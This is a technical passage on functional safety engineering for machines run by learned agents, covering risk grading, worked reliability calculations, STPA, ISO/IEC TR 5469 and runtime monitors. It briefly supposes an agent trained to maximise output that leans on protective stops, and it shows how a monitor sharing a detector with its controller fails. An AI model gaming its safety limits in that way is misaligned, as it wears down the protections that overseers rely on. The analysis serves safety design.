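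Missing reports affect the incident counts for driverless and manned trucks differently. Software records a driverless truck's lane departures, while the driver of a manned truck has to report a near miss and may fear blame. But damage to a truck with no driver can be recorded as a financial loss rather than a safety incident, and a company with a new automation project may be reluctant to publicise its accidents. These errors won't reliably cancel out. Pascoe and colleagues warn against treating the incident frequency as an absolute measure of driverless safety, and their own unexplained yearly rates support that advice.

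A site that installs a learned agent can collect better evidence than most of these studies had. It can record operating hours separately for each mode and model version, log the agent's instructions and commands alongside the machine's movements, and count every unintended movement, whether or not anyone was nearby. It should keep the same kind of records for the manned or programmed machine for some months before the agent is installed, using the same sensors where possible. Otherwise the first comparison will have the same fault as Jimblebar's, because the new machine will be closely monitored while the drivers' near misses went unreported.

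## Identifying hazards and setting the required reliability

No safety function works every time, so engineers have to decide how often each one may fail. They do this with a risk assessment, which starts with a description of the machine and ends with a required reliability grade for each safety function. This procedure works well for a haul truck but badly for a general-purpose agent, because nobody can list the agent's tasks in advance and its own mistakes determine how often the safety functions have to act.

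### Describing the machine and listing its hazards

Machine builders usually follow ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing the risks of machinery. *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) goes through its steps. The assessor first sets the machine's limits, such as who will use it and with what training, how far its parts move, how long they last, and how much dust and heat they must withstand. The limits also cover any misuse the builder can reasonably foresee.

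Identifying the hazards of a driverless truck mostly means describing the people around it. NSW Resources asks mines to consider pedestrians (authorised or not), people in other vehicles, and people on structures such as a conveyor above a stockpile. Inspections, road repairs and operator changes on manned machines bring people into the autonomous zone.

People who design, operate and maintain the machine then meet to list its hazards, usually with a checklist. The ISO 12100 checklist includes repetitive work and monotony as well as crushing and burns, so an assessor who used all of it would at least consider the strain injuries at robotic warehouses. The NSW Resources list for autonomous mines includes radio communications, cybersecurity and the choice of operating mode. It also includes changes in the weather, which led to the 2019 collision at Jimblebar.

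A more systematic method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the chemical industry developed for process plants. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes how a team combines each property of the process with guide words such as "more", "less", "reverse" and "late". For "more pressure" in a chemical plant, the team asks what could overfill a vessel. On a haul road, the team would ask whether a missing speed limit could cause "more speed", or a wet ramp "late braking".

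For each hazard on the list, ISO 12100 puts changes to the design first, protective devices second, and warnings and training last. For example, an overpass that keeps light vehicles off the haul road is a design change and needs no sensor or SIL.

### Grading each safety function

The required grade depends on how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether a person could get out of the way. ISO 13849 simplifies this to whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether exposure is rare or frequent, and whether the person can avoid the harm. The mildest combination requires PL a and the worst requires PL e.

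Lundteigen considers a circular saw whose operator regularly opens a door to clear metal shavings. The injury could be fatal and the operator is often exposed, but the operator can see the blade and has room to step back. The function that stops the blade when the door opens therefore needs PL d. If the operator could hardly avoid the blade, it would need PL e.

IEC 62061 uses scores instead. The assessor adds points for exposure, probability and avoidance, then looks up the total and the severity in a table. The saw gets 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 points at the highest severity, which gives SIL 2. A meeting between a haul truck and a light vehicle could plausibly get the same score if light vehicles use the road daily and a collision is possible but unlikely. One more point for any of the three would raise the requirement to SIL 3, which allows only a tenth as many failures. Two competent teams could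 easily differ by a point, so a reviewer should ask for the reasons behind each score as well as the total.

Lundteigen gives these bands for the SILs. A rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour means one dangerous failure per million hours on average.

| SIL | Function needed less than once a year: probability of failure on demand | Function needed more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour | PL with the same hourly band |
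|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b and c |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none |

PL a covers 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, which is too unreliable for any SIL. IEC 62061 does not offer SIL 4, which railway signalling uses. The two machinery standards use only the hourly figures, because most machine safety functions act often. The 2025 draft in iTeh Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* still has both sets of targets, so the bands will probably remain in the coming revision of IEC 61508.

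The grade applies to a single safety function, not to the whole machine. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) quotes the definition in IEC 61508, which ties each safety function to "a specific hazardous event". A truck might need SIL 2 for stopping when a vehicle enters its path and SIL 1 for preventing an unexpected start, so calling it "a SIL 2 truck" would be unclear. Even if the parts are certified, the builder must still confirm the level for the complete function, according to guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

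### A worked example on a haul road

Suppose that a mine wants to know how reliable a truck's stop function must be when a light vehicle enters its path. The example rests on four assumptions:

- A light vehicle enters the truck's path once a year.
- The other protections fail to prevent a collision 1 time in 10.
- Half of the collisions kill someone.
- The mine will tolerate one death per 10,000 years from this hazard.

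Without the stop function, the expected number of deaths would be:

1 per year × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 per year

That is one death every 20 years. The tolerable rate is 0.0001 per year, so the stop function has to make up the difference:

0.0001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.002

The function may fail at most 2 times in 1,000 demands, which is in the SIL 2 band.

The first assumption is about the right size. At Jimblebar, driverless trucks detected a possible collision with another machine 135 times in roughly 499,000 hours, or about 1.6 times a year for a truck that works 6,000 hours a year. Not all of these detections involved light vehicles.

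Credit for other protections needs more care. NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025) names five critical controls against collisions with autonomous equipment: mine layout, separation of people from machines, proximity detection and collision avoidance, suitable autonomous systems, and effective isolation of energy. An assessor cannot simply credit each with a factor of ten. Collision avoidance is the stop function itself, so crediting it separately would count the same brakes twice. The most obvious remaining protection is the light-vehicle driver, who sees a warning on the screen and stops. HSE typically assumes that a person fails to take the right action 1 time in 10, even in a well-designed system, and at best 1 time in 100. The driver can be credited only if the screen and the truck's stop function do not depend on the same radio link or position data.

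The result also depends on the other two assumptions. NSW Resources treats a single death as the maximum reasonable consequence when a driverless machine encounters one person. If every collision killed someone, the stop function could fail no more than 1 time in 1,000. That figure is exactly on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, and in such cases Lundteigen chooses the stricter grade.

A mine has to choose the tolerable rate. Lundteigen reports that the offshore oil industry often uses one in 10,000 years for the loss of a main safety function, such as an escape route, and typically a tenth of that rate for each event that could cause the loss. A mine that adopted the stricter figure for its trucks would need SIL 3. It would also have to state whether the target applies to each truck or to the whole fleet. If it applies to each truck, a fleet of 50 could average one death every 200 years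 and still be within the limit.

A real assessment would include more than one cause. In layer of protection analysis, a method from the chemical industry, assessors list every event that could lead to the same accident, multiply each event's frequency by the failure probabilities of the protections that apply to it, and add the results. In Lundteigen's example of a pressurised tank, the planned protections would allow an explosion once in 833 years, but the target was once in 10,000. Adding a safety function that fails 1 time in 20 reduced the frequency to about once in 16,700 years.

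### The same target when demands are frequent

If vehicles enter the truck's path every week, the probability of failure on demand is no longer the most useful measure. Once the stop function breaks, it will not be long before someone needs it. Engineers therefore limit how often the function may break in the first place. With the other assumptions unchanged, the limit is:

0.0001 per year ÷ (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.002 failures per year

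0.002 ÷ 8,760 hours = 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour

This is also SIL 2. It equals one dangerous failure in about 500 years of continuous operation.

The calculation assumes that someone discovers the failure the first time the function doesn't respond, and takes the truck out of service. If nobody noticed, vehicles would keep entering the path until the other protections failed too. The mine could then no longer count those protections in the calculation, and the limit would fall to 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is in the SIL 3 range. A truck that tests its own brakes and reports faults can therefore meet the target with less reliable parts than one whose faults go unnoticed.

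### Adding up a chain of hardware

A safety function works only if every part of its chain works, so its failure rate is the sum of the failure rates of its parts. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), Ding, Cui and colleagues quote a worked example from their employer, Siemens, for an emergency stop on a conventional machine.

| Part of the chain | Dangerous failures per hour (ISO 13849) |
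|---|---|
| Emergency-stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Safety controller with its input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Two contactors that cut the power | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The total corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years. This rate is slightly below the range for PL e, but PL e is the highest grade, so the function counts as PL e.

This chain would use only about 3% of the 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour allowed in the haul-road example. A truck has different parts and would need its own figures for the brakes and for the sensor that detects the vehicle. But the comparison suggests that good control hardware need not be the main source of failures. If vehicle detection fails at ten times the total allowed rate, a better controller makes almost no difference.

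Such tables also give more decimal places than the method's precision justifies. Ding and colleagues also calculated results for the same equipment under IEC 62061. The figure for the contactors is 7.30 × 10⁻⁹, five times the first figure, and the total is 1.24 × 10⁻⁸. One likely reason is that the second calculation assumes that 10% of dangerous failures affect both contactors at once. The conclusion is the same under both standards because SIL 3 and PL e share a band, but a single assumption can change the calculated figures considerably.

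More importantly, these figures cover only random hardware failures. If a programmer reverses a condition in the stop logic, the table has no failure rate for that fault. Standards address such systematic failures through rules for how people develop the system, and these rules are stricter at higher SILs. Lundteigen describes some of them. At SIL 3 and above, IEC 61508 highly recommends automated checks on error-prone parts of a program, and a builder who omits them has to explain why. One commercial safety controller forbids loops in safety programs written in a common text-based language and blocks the installation of code that breaks certain rules.

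This approach rests on the engineering judgement that a clear specification, simple code and independent checks leave few enough software faults, not on proof that there are none. Lundteigen doubts that this judgement can extend to AI, partly because training data specify a network's behaviour only implicitly, and reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI in safety functions. If a camera network detects vehicles for the stop function, adding up the failure rates of the camera, processor and brakes gives a correct total but leaves out the main risk, which is that the network misses a vehicle. It might miss dusty vehicles every week even if the processor fails only once in 10,000 years.

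### The limit on credit for ordinary control systems

Builders often avoid this problem by leaving the learned component outside the safety functions. The agent runs the machine, and a separate conventional system stops it when necessary. The agent is then part of the ordinary control system, and IEC 61508 limits the reliability anyone may assume for such a system.

IEC's summary of the rule appears in Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System...*, a support page from a maker of automation equipment. A builder may treat a control system as not safety-related under four conditions:

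- The risk assessment allows for a dangerous failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour.
- The builder shows that the system actually achieves the rate in the assessment.
- The builder determines all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes.
- The control system is separate from, and independent of, every safety-related system.

The limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, or one failure in about 11 years, is the upper end of the SIL 1 band. Claiming a lower failure rate for a control system means claiming the reliability of a safety function. HSE's guidance therefore treats such a system as safety-related and holds it to the requirements for one. For the same reason, an ordinary control system that responds to someone else's error must be assumed to fail at least 1 time in 10.

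HSE adds that a control system failure should be counted as a cause of a hazard, so the control system can't also be counted as protection against it. An agent that checks its own plan before acting may well make fewer mistakes, and the builder can include that improvement in the agent's measured error rate. But neither the self-check nor a second copy of the same model is an additional layer of protection.

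The rule limits how reliable a builder may claim a system is without proof, but it does not guarantee that any system is that reliable. A conventional controller with a long service history may achieve a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. A new agent may fail far more often, and the assessment must then use that higher rate.

### What follows from one dangerous command per 100 hours

Suppose an agent that controls one machine issues one dangerous command per 100 hours. This rate is illustrative, but not absurdly pessimistic for a system that makes many decisions an hour. At 0.01 per hour, it is a thousand times the lowest rate that may be claimed for an ordinary control system. If the machine runs all year, the agent places about 88 demands on the machine's protections, compared with one a year from light vehicles in the earlier example.

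With the same tolerable death rate and the same credit for other protections, the stop function may still let through only 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous events per hour. The share of dangerous commands it may miss is therefore:

2.3 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.01 = 2.3 × 10⁻⁵

That is about 1 in 44,000. As a probability of failure on demand, it falls in the SIL 4 band.

The main difficulty is commands that an intact stop function does not catch. If its sensor misses a person in 1 out of every 1,000 dangerous situations, perhaps because the person is crouching, the stop function is still good enough for one demand a year. At 88 demands a year, however, the missed detections lead to one death in about 230 years, which is 44 times the tolerable rate. Broken hardware is less of a problem. A stop circuit that breaks once in 500 years meets the allowance however often the agent triggers it, provided that someone notices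 the break at the next demand.

The requirement depends on the circumstances. If people are near the machine for only a tenth of the agent's dangerous commands, the stop function can be allowed to miss about 1 in 4,400. But the credit for the light-vehicle driver may disappear, because the driver's screen doesn't help if the agent sends the truck off its reserved path. In either case, a better stop function alone is unlikely to be enough, so the builder also has to lower the rate of dangerous commands, keep people further away or reduce the harm that a command can do.

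Frequent demands also wear out the protection. Lundteigen calculates the failure rate of a contactor with a rated life of two million switching cycles. It has about 2 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour if used once a day, but about 2 × 10⁻⁶ if used once a minute over a 16-hour day. The higher rate alone would limit a function without further safeguards to SIL 1. A programmed machine rarely triggers its own protective stop in normal operation, but an agent trained to maximise output might work right up to the limit and rely on the protective stop to halt it if its training did not penalise being stopped. The site should therefore count protective stops and compare the number with the demand rate in the risk assessment. A rising count means the assessment is out of date, even if every stop worked.

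### Tasks that nobody can list in advance

An agent also makes the other conditions in the rule harder to meet. The builder needs many hours of operation with one unchanged version to show that the agent achieves its assumed failure rate. The builder can keep the agent separate from the safety systems, but only if the agent cannot reach their settings through the plant network. The hardest condition to meet is determining all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes.

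Assessors can list every job a haul truck does when they assess its risks. A robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, however, might be asked to clear a bench on which someone has left a knife, a bottle of solvent and a cup of hot coffee. Each object brings a different hazard, and all of them may have been put there after the risk assessment. Without a list of hazardous events, the assessors cannot compile a complete list of safety functions and assign a safety integrity level to each.

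It also becomes uncertain whether workers can avoid the hazard. Workers can step clear of a programmed machine partly because they have learned what it does next. If an agent moves the same arm differently each time, the answer to the third question in ISO 13849 may change from "possible" to "scarcely possible". For a serious injury with frequent exposure, that raises the requirement from PL d to PL e without any change to the arm.

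Assessors can consider what the machine can physically do and ignore what the agent is supposed to do. They assume that the agent may give any command the machine will accept, at any moment. For a robot arm, they then estimate the possible injury from its greatest speed, force and reach, and from the most dangerous object the site allows it to hold. This keeps the assessment finite but leads to strict requirements. The builder can relax them by limiting the machine, for example with a slower arm or a gripper that cannot hold a blade. The site has to enforce those limits outside the agent, because the assessment cannot rely on the agent to obey them.

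HSE's guidance describes using a learning system for direct process control as novel and calls for an adequate assessment of the risks. It was written when parts of IEC 61508 were still in draft, and it does not explain how to do such an assessment. According to IEC, the forthcoming third edition of the standard will clarify how AI, human factors and security fit into its scope, but will limit the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and refer readers to outside guidance for the rest.

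### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Assuming that the agent may give any command works well for speed and force, but it is less useful for commands that are dangerous only in certain circumstances. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a better method for those. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it for accidents in which every component works as designed but the system still does something unsafe.

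The analysis has four steps. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. It then draws the system as a set of human and automatic controllers, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. Next, it identifies when each command would be unsafe. Finally, it works out what could cause each unsafe command and what would prevent it.

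Take a language-model agent that can start and stop a conveyor. The team asks the same four questions about the start command.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent does not give it when it should | The crusher keeps feeding a stopped conveyor, and rock spills onto a walkway |
| The agent gives it when it should not | The conveyor starts while a fitter is working inside it |
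| The agent gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The conveyor starts before the warning horn has cleared the area |
| The command lasts too long or ends too soon | A fitter asks for a short movement of the belt, and the belt keeps running |

In the case of the fitter inside the conveyor, the team then looks for reasons the agent might treat the start as safe. The maintenance software may have closed the job when the spare part arrived. The fitter's padlock may not appear in the data the agent receives. An instruction from the previous shift may still be in the agent's memory. The motor, sensors and network all work in each case, so a list of component failures would include none of these causes.

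The resulting requirement does not depend on the agent's reasoning. The motor must have no power while a fitter's padlock is on the isolating switch, whatever command arrives. A mechanical switch can meet this requirement without a SIL. If the site relies on an electronic interlock on the guard door instead, the interlock is a safety function, and the team grades it in the usual way.

STPA suits a language-model agent because the agent has a finite number of commands, even if people can give it an unlimited number of tasks. The team starts with four questions about each command, so an agent with twelve commands gives them 48 questions. STPA also covers the actions of people in the system. At Jimblebar in 2019, nobody lowered the trucks' speed limit after the rain, and a team using STPA would consider what happens when that command isn't given.

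STPA is less useful for a VLA, whose commands are small movements that can be safe or unsafe depending on everything around the arm. The team has to group these movements into larger actions, such as reaching into a shared area or releasing an object, and may group them badly. Even with a short list of commands, the analysis can miss a dangerous circumstance that nobody on the team thinks of, or a harmful sequence of individually safe commands. STPA also gives no failure rates, so a site still needs the risk calculation to decide how reliable the door interlock must be. That calculation requires an estimate of how often the agent will try to start the conveyor with someone inside.

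## Deciding which functions a learned controller may perform

Once a site knows which safety functions a machine needs and how reliable each must be, it has to decide which functions a learned component may perform. The usual arrangement is to keep the learned controller out of the safety functions. This works where engineers can set numerical limits on quantities that a simple sensor can measure. It is much harder to do where a safety function has to tell a person from an object, because that may itself require a trained network.

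### Three ways to combine AI with a safety function

The main published guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. A technical report sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a machine to it. TR 5469 still fills a gap, because the established functional safety standards do not cover AI and some forbid it.

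TR 5469 covers three arrangements. In one, the AI is part of the safety function. For example, it might recognise a pedestrian on camera and trigger the brake, so the safety function fails if the AI misses the pedestrian.

In another arrangement, a conventional safety function guards a machine that AI controls. A vision-language-action (VLA) model might move a robot arm while a laser scanner cuts the power when anyone comes close. Manufacturers want this arrangement because conventionally programmed robots cope badly with variations in materials and products. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a project in which the German research institute developed a safety architecture for Hitachi so that industrial robots could use AI-based controllers.

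AI can also help engineers design a safety function and play no part once the machine is running. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, used a language model to turn the text of ISO 13849 into a rule for a robot that works near people:

distance to the person ≥ maximum approach speed × signal delay + 1.5 × braking distance

Ordinary code then checks the rule while the robot runs. An engineer can inspect the formula, unlike a network's weights, and inspection matters here because the formula leaves little room for a person who keeps walking while the robot brakes. A robot that brakes from 1 m/s in 0.2 m takes 0.4 seconds to stop. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.64 m in that time, but the formula adds only half the braking distance, or 0.1 m, to allow for this. Every robot built to the rule would have the same error.

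### What the usage levels and technology classes permit

TR 5469 sorts each use of AI in two ways. The usage level describes how close the AI is to the safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but without automatic decisions, for example to diagnose faults |
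| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function, with enough separation and control to have no effect on it |

The technology class describes how fully established methods apply to the component. Developers can build and review a Class I component entirely under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but developers can identify other methods for the rest. For Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough.

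At levels A1 to C, a Class I component follows the existing standards, a Class II component needs additional requirements worked out for the application, and a Class III component has no known way to be accepted. At level D, the existing standards apply to all three classes. The AI may keep learning in operation only at level D, so an agent that changes its behaviour through memory probably fits only there.

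One system can contain components of different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III. A neural network that only detects people in camera images could plausibly reach Class II, since developers can at least define a correct answer. A VLA that accepts open-ended instructions looks like Class III, because nobody can write down the correct movement for every instruction and scene.

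A builder who wants a VLA or a language-model agent to control a machine therefore has to show that this use is level D, and running the agent on a separate computer is not enough to show it. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, and an agent that issues one dangerous command per 100 hours does that. If the risk assessment depends on the agent's error rate staying low, the agent arguably belongs at level C, where there is no accepted way to use a Class III component. The case for level D is stronger if the safety function is adequate at the highest demand rate the machine could produce, or if a conventional counter locks the machine out after a set number of protective stops.

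ISO and IEC are developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It began as a single document, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, but now has three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards institute, describes Part 1, which contains the requirements. DIN also lists Part 2, which contains guidance. Part 3, which gives examples of application, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

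BSI, the British standards body, says a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series, which keeps the three arrangements. The main change is that a technical specification can set requirements, so a builder could eventually claim conformity with Part 1. A committee draft can still change in substance, so a project starting now can borrow its ideas but cannot rely on its wording.

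### How ready the robot models are

If robot models came with good safety evidence, builders would depend less on the equipment around the models. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) examines whether they do. A robotic foundation model is a broadly trained model that developers can adapt to many tasks or robots, and VLAs are the best-known kind. The three researchers, two of them at Siemens, derived 149 criteria from a review of 125 publications on industrial robotics and used them to assess 324 models that can handle objects. The criteria fall under eleven headings, including safety and compliance, real-time performance, precision, and cost and integration.

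Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 had the highest score, 0.12, having met 18 of the 149 criteria. It met one criterion for safety and compliance and none for precision, real-time performance or integration. Across all 324 models, results were very uneven from one heading to another.

| Heading | Models that met at least one criterion | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability and flexibility | 75.6% | 8.9% |
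| Benchmarking and evaluation | 75.3% | 9.9% |
| Cost and integration | 7.1% | 0.8% |
| Real-time performance | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Safety and compliance | 3.4% | 0.3% |

The safety figure corresponds to 11 models. Although 81% of papers contained material relevant to reacting safely in real time, only one model met that criterion. Sirius-Fleet, which predicts when a robot's actions will go wrong and lets a person intervene, had the best safety score, 0.22.

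These numbers are approximate because a language model, GPT-5.1, made all 48,276 judgements from the published papers. An expert checked three papers and agreed with 96.6% of the answers, but answering "no" every time would have scored 93%, because the expert's answer was "no" for 416 of the 447 items. Kube and colleagues regard the scores as cautious because the model missed 23% of the criteria the expert accepted. However, it also accepted eight that the expert rejected, so its total of 32 was close to the expert's 31. The scores are therefore probably about right on average, not clearly too low.

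The survey also covers only what developers published, so it leaves out safety tests that companies ran privately. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Even so, a builder who downloads one of these models should expect almost no safety evidence with it. Kube and colleagues recommend layered systems, in which developers can test the verification and safety components separately from the model that generates the movements.

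### How a runtime monitor guards a learned controller

A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler component that checks the learned controller's proposed actions and overrides them when a limit is near. For example, if a warehouse robot's learned controller chooses its speed and direction, the monitor checks those choices many times a second.

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as driving forward at 2 m/s.
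2. The monitor reads the robot's speed and position, and the distance to the nearest object, from its own sensors.
3. It calculates whether the robot could still stop in time if it carried out the action and then had to brake.
4. If so, the monitor passes the command to the motors. If not, it blocks the command, and a simple fallback controller slows or stops the robot.

Suppose the robot takes 0.3 seconds to respond and then brakes at 1.5 m/s², while a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. At 2 m/s, the robot needs:

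robot: 2 × 0.3 + 2² ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 1.9 m

person: 1.6 × (0.3 + 2 ÷ 1.5) = 2.6 m

The total is about 4.5 m. If the nearest object is 3 m away, the monitor rejects the command. At 1 m/s the robot needs only 2.2 m, so the monitor would allow that speed.

The check has to look ahead because a moving machine can't stop instantly. If the monitor waited until the robot was too close, it would be too late to brake. Control engineers do this with barrier functions. In the example, the function is the measured distance minus the stopping distance, and the monitor permits only actions that keep this value above zero. A robot arm needs similar limits on its force, its gripper speed and the space it may enter.

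TR 5469 warns that simple limits can be so tight that the learned controller merely imitates the limiter, which removes the reason for using a learned controller. A fixed limit of 1 m/s would be safe in the example but would slow the robot even in an empty aisle. A limit that depends on distance avoids this but requires a more complicated monitor and a sensor that the builder has to trust.

The arrangement works only under three conditions. First, engineers must be able to write the limits down. Limits on speed and distance are easy to write, but a limit on motion cannot express that a conveyor must not start with a fitter inside it, or that a cup contains something corrosive. Second, the monitor must detect the hazard early enough. If a machine is moving at 2 m/s and someone steps out from behind a rack 2 m ahead, even a perfect sensor is no help. Third, the fallback must lead to a safe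 state. Braking is a good fallback for a warehouse robot on a level floor, but a poor one for a haul truck on a wet ramp or for an arm that would drop its load.

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applies this arrangement to a small four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. The routine controller was a standard navigation package, not a trained network, but its estimates could also be wrong. A separate safety program stopped the robot when its lidar measured an obstacle within 5 cm. The researchers proved that whenever the program registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped, and that the component between the two programs and the wheels sends a speed of zero whenever a stop request is active.

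In simulation, the safety program intervened so often that the researchers had to adjust the navigation settings, and it still intervened several times afterwards. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into the robot's path, and the robot stopped every time.

The proofs have limits. The word "eventually" in them sets no deadline, and a robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers 5 cm in a tenth of a second. The component that passes commands to the wheels blocks them only when it receives a stop request, so the robot could keep moving if the safety program crashed or its connection broke. An industrial safety circuit normally requires a continuous signal to keep the machine running. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge other limitations: stopping beside a hazard may not be safe, and the method suits only places where people can state the safety rules explicitly.

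### When one error defeats both the controller and the monitor

The robot in *Safe-ROS* has another weakness, which its designers accepted for a prototype. The navigation package and the safety program use the same lidar and run on the same computer. If the lidar misses a thin pole, neither program can respond to it.

Sharing a learned detector is worse. Suppose a warehouse robot's controller and monitor both get the positions of people from one camera network. A worker walks past with a large box that hides the upper body, and the network fails to detect the worker. The controller proposes a speed of 2 m/s, and the monitor approves it because it finds no one in the position data. The robot would then hit the worker even if the monitor's code were correct.

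A simple calculation shows how much sharing costs. Suppose the controller's detector and the monitor's detector each miss one person in 100.

| Relationship between the two detectors | Both miss the same person |
|---|---|
| Completely independent | 1 in 10,000 |
| A tenth of each detector's misses are shared | about 1 in 900 |
| The same detector | 1 in 100 |

Even when only a tenth of the misses are shared, those shared misses account for nearly all the remaining risk. In the haul-road example, the stop function must miss no more than 1 demand in 500. The partly independent pair would meet that limit, but the shared detector would not.

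Adding a second network to the same camera removes some shared errors, but glare or a dirty lens still affects both networks. Two cameras running copies of one network share every gap in its training data. The prototype by Huang and colleagues puts learned vision inside the safety function and runs it on two matching computers, each of which can keep protecting people while the other restarts. If both computers run the same network, the second helps when hardware breaks but not when the network fails to recognise a person. The researchers designed the prototype with PL d in mind, but it has no certificate.

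TR 5469 suggests making redundant networks differ in development teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. Using different kinds of sensor is probably the most convincing of these, because a lidar and a camera fail for different physical reasons. The builder should still test whether the two sensors miss the same people.

A monitor can also watch a detector's output for signs of trouble. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested this on a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images from a driving simulator. The rule was that the network must detect any pedestrian within 30 m with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network broke the rule 31 times without signalling an error, and the monitor caught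 29 of these failures.

The monitor worked mostly by detecting inconsistencies. In one case, glare hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor raised the alarm because a person it had been tracking nearby had suddenly vanished. If the network had never detected that person, the monitor would have had no inconsistency to detect. The two failures it missed were similar, because the network confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue.

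Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that forbids the network from labeling a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check that rule because it has a record of which objects are pedestrians. A working machine has no such record, so it would still need an independent sensor. With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could also be anywhere from about 79% to 99%. The monitor is useful for finding weaknesses in a network, but a site could not give it much credit in a risk calculation.

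### Certified laser scanners and learned vision

A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam through a flat plane, measures the distance to whatever reflects it, and stops the machine if anything is inside a set area. It doesn't need to recognize the object, so a shin, a pallet and a cardboard box all have the same effect. The manufacturer can therefore state the smallest and darkest object the scanner must detect, and a test laboratory can check that it does. These scanners typically reach PL d.

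The same simplicity limits what scanners can detect. A scanner mounted near the floor will not detect someone leaning into the robot's path above its scanning plane. It also cannot tell a pallet that the machine has to pick up from a person kneeling beside the pallet, so builders often shrink or switch off part of the protected area during the final approach. Learned vision can cover the whole scene and recognise a person in it, but its errors depend on clothing, posture, lighting and whatever else was rare in the training data.

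A SIL or PL for a learned sensor has to cover these errors as well as broken electronics. BSI's *Safety of machinery* describes IEC 62998-1, which relates sensors that protect people to PL and SIL grades. The standard emphasizes how dependably a sensor detects people and sets environmental tests for indoor and outdoor use. A 2026 draft of a new edition, listed in iTeh Standards' *Varnost strojev* (2026), allows for new kinds of sensors and detection methods.

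At least one learned person detector had a SIL certificate by late 2026. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced SIL 1 certification under EN 61508 for a camera sensor that stops a machine, or prevents it from starting, when it detects a person in a critical zone. The company called it the first certified camera sensor of its kind. SIL 1 is one level below the SIL 2 that the haul-road example required. A buyer would also need to know what lighting, distances, postures and clothing the certificate covers, since a detector tested in a bright factory may do much worse in a dusty mine.

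Some learned cameras have a different type of certificate. LUIS, a German supplier, sells an AI camera for construction machinery that meets the GS-Bau-70 and GS-Bau-71 test standards. These certificates do not give the camera a SIL or PL, so a builder cannot rely on them to use it in a PL d function.

Other recent sensors reach higher grades, apparently without learned recognition. Sick's safeVisionary2 is a time-of-flight camera, which measures the distance to each point in view by timing how long light takes to travel. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* reports that the camera has PL c. *3D time-of-flight sensor makes cobots safer* reports that the camera can monitor the space at head height around a robot arm, so the arm has to stop only when someone's head enters the work area.

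Two products, one American and one Norwegian, reached PL d in 2026. InternetUA's *Нова система машинного зору відкриває шлях до спільних робочих зон* (2026) reports that rating for Sensory Robotics' SR-1, which replaces the fence around a robot arm with moving virtual zones. The article's description of the SR-1 mentions 3D vision, other sensors and software, but no trained model. New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* reports SIL 2 and PL d for Sonair's ultrasonic sensor. Its title is too broad, because Sick's 3D camera was already certified. *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* (Begg, 2026) limits the claim to ultrasonic sensors.

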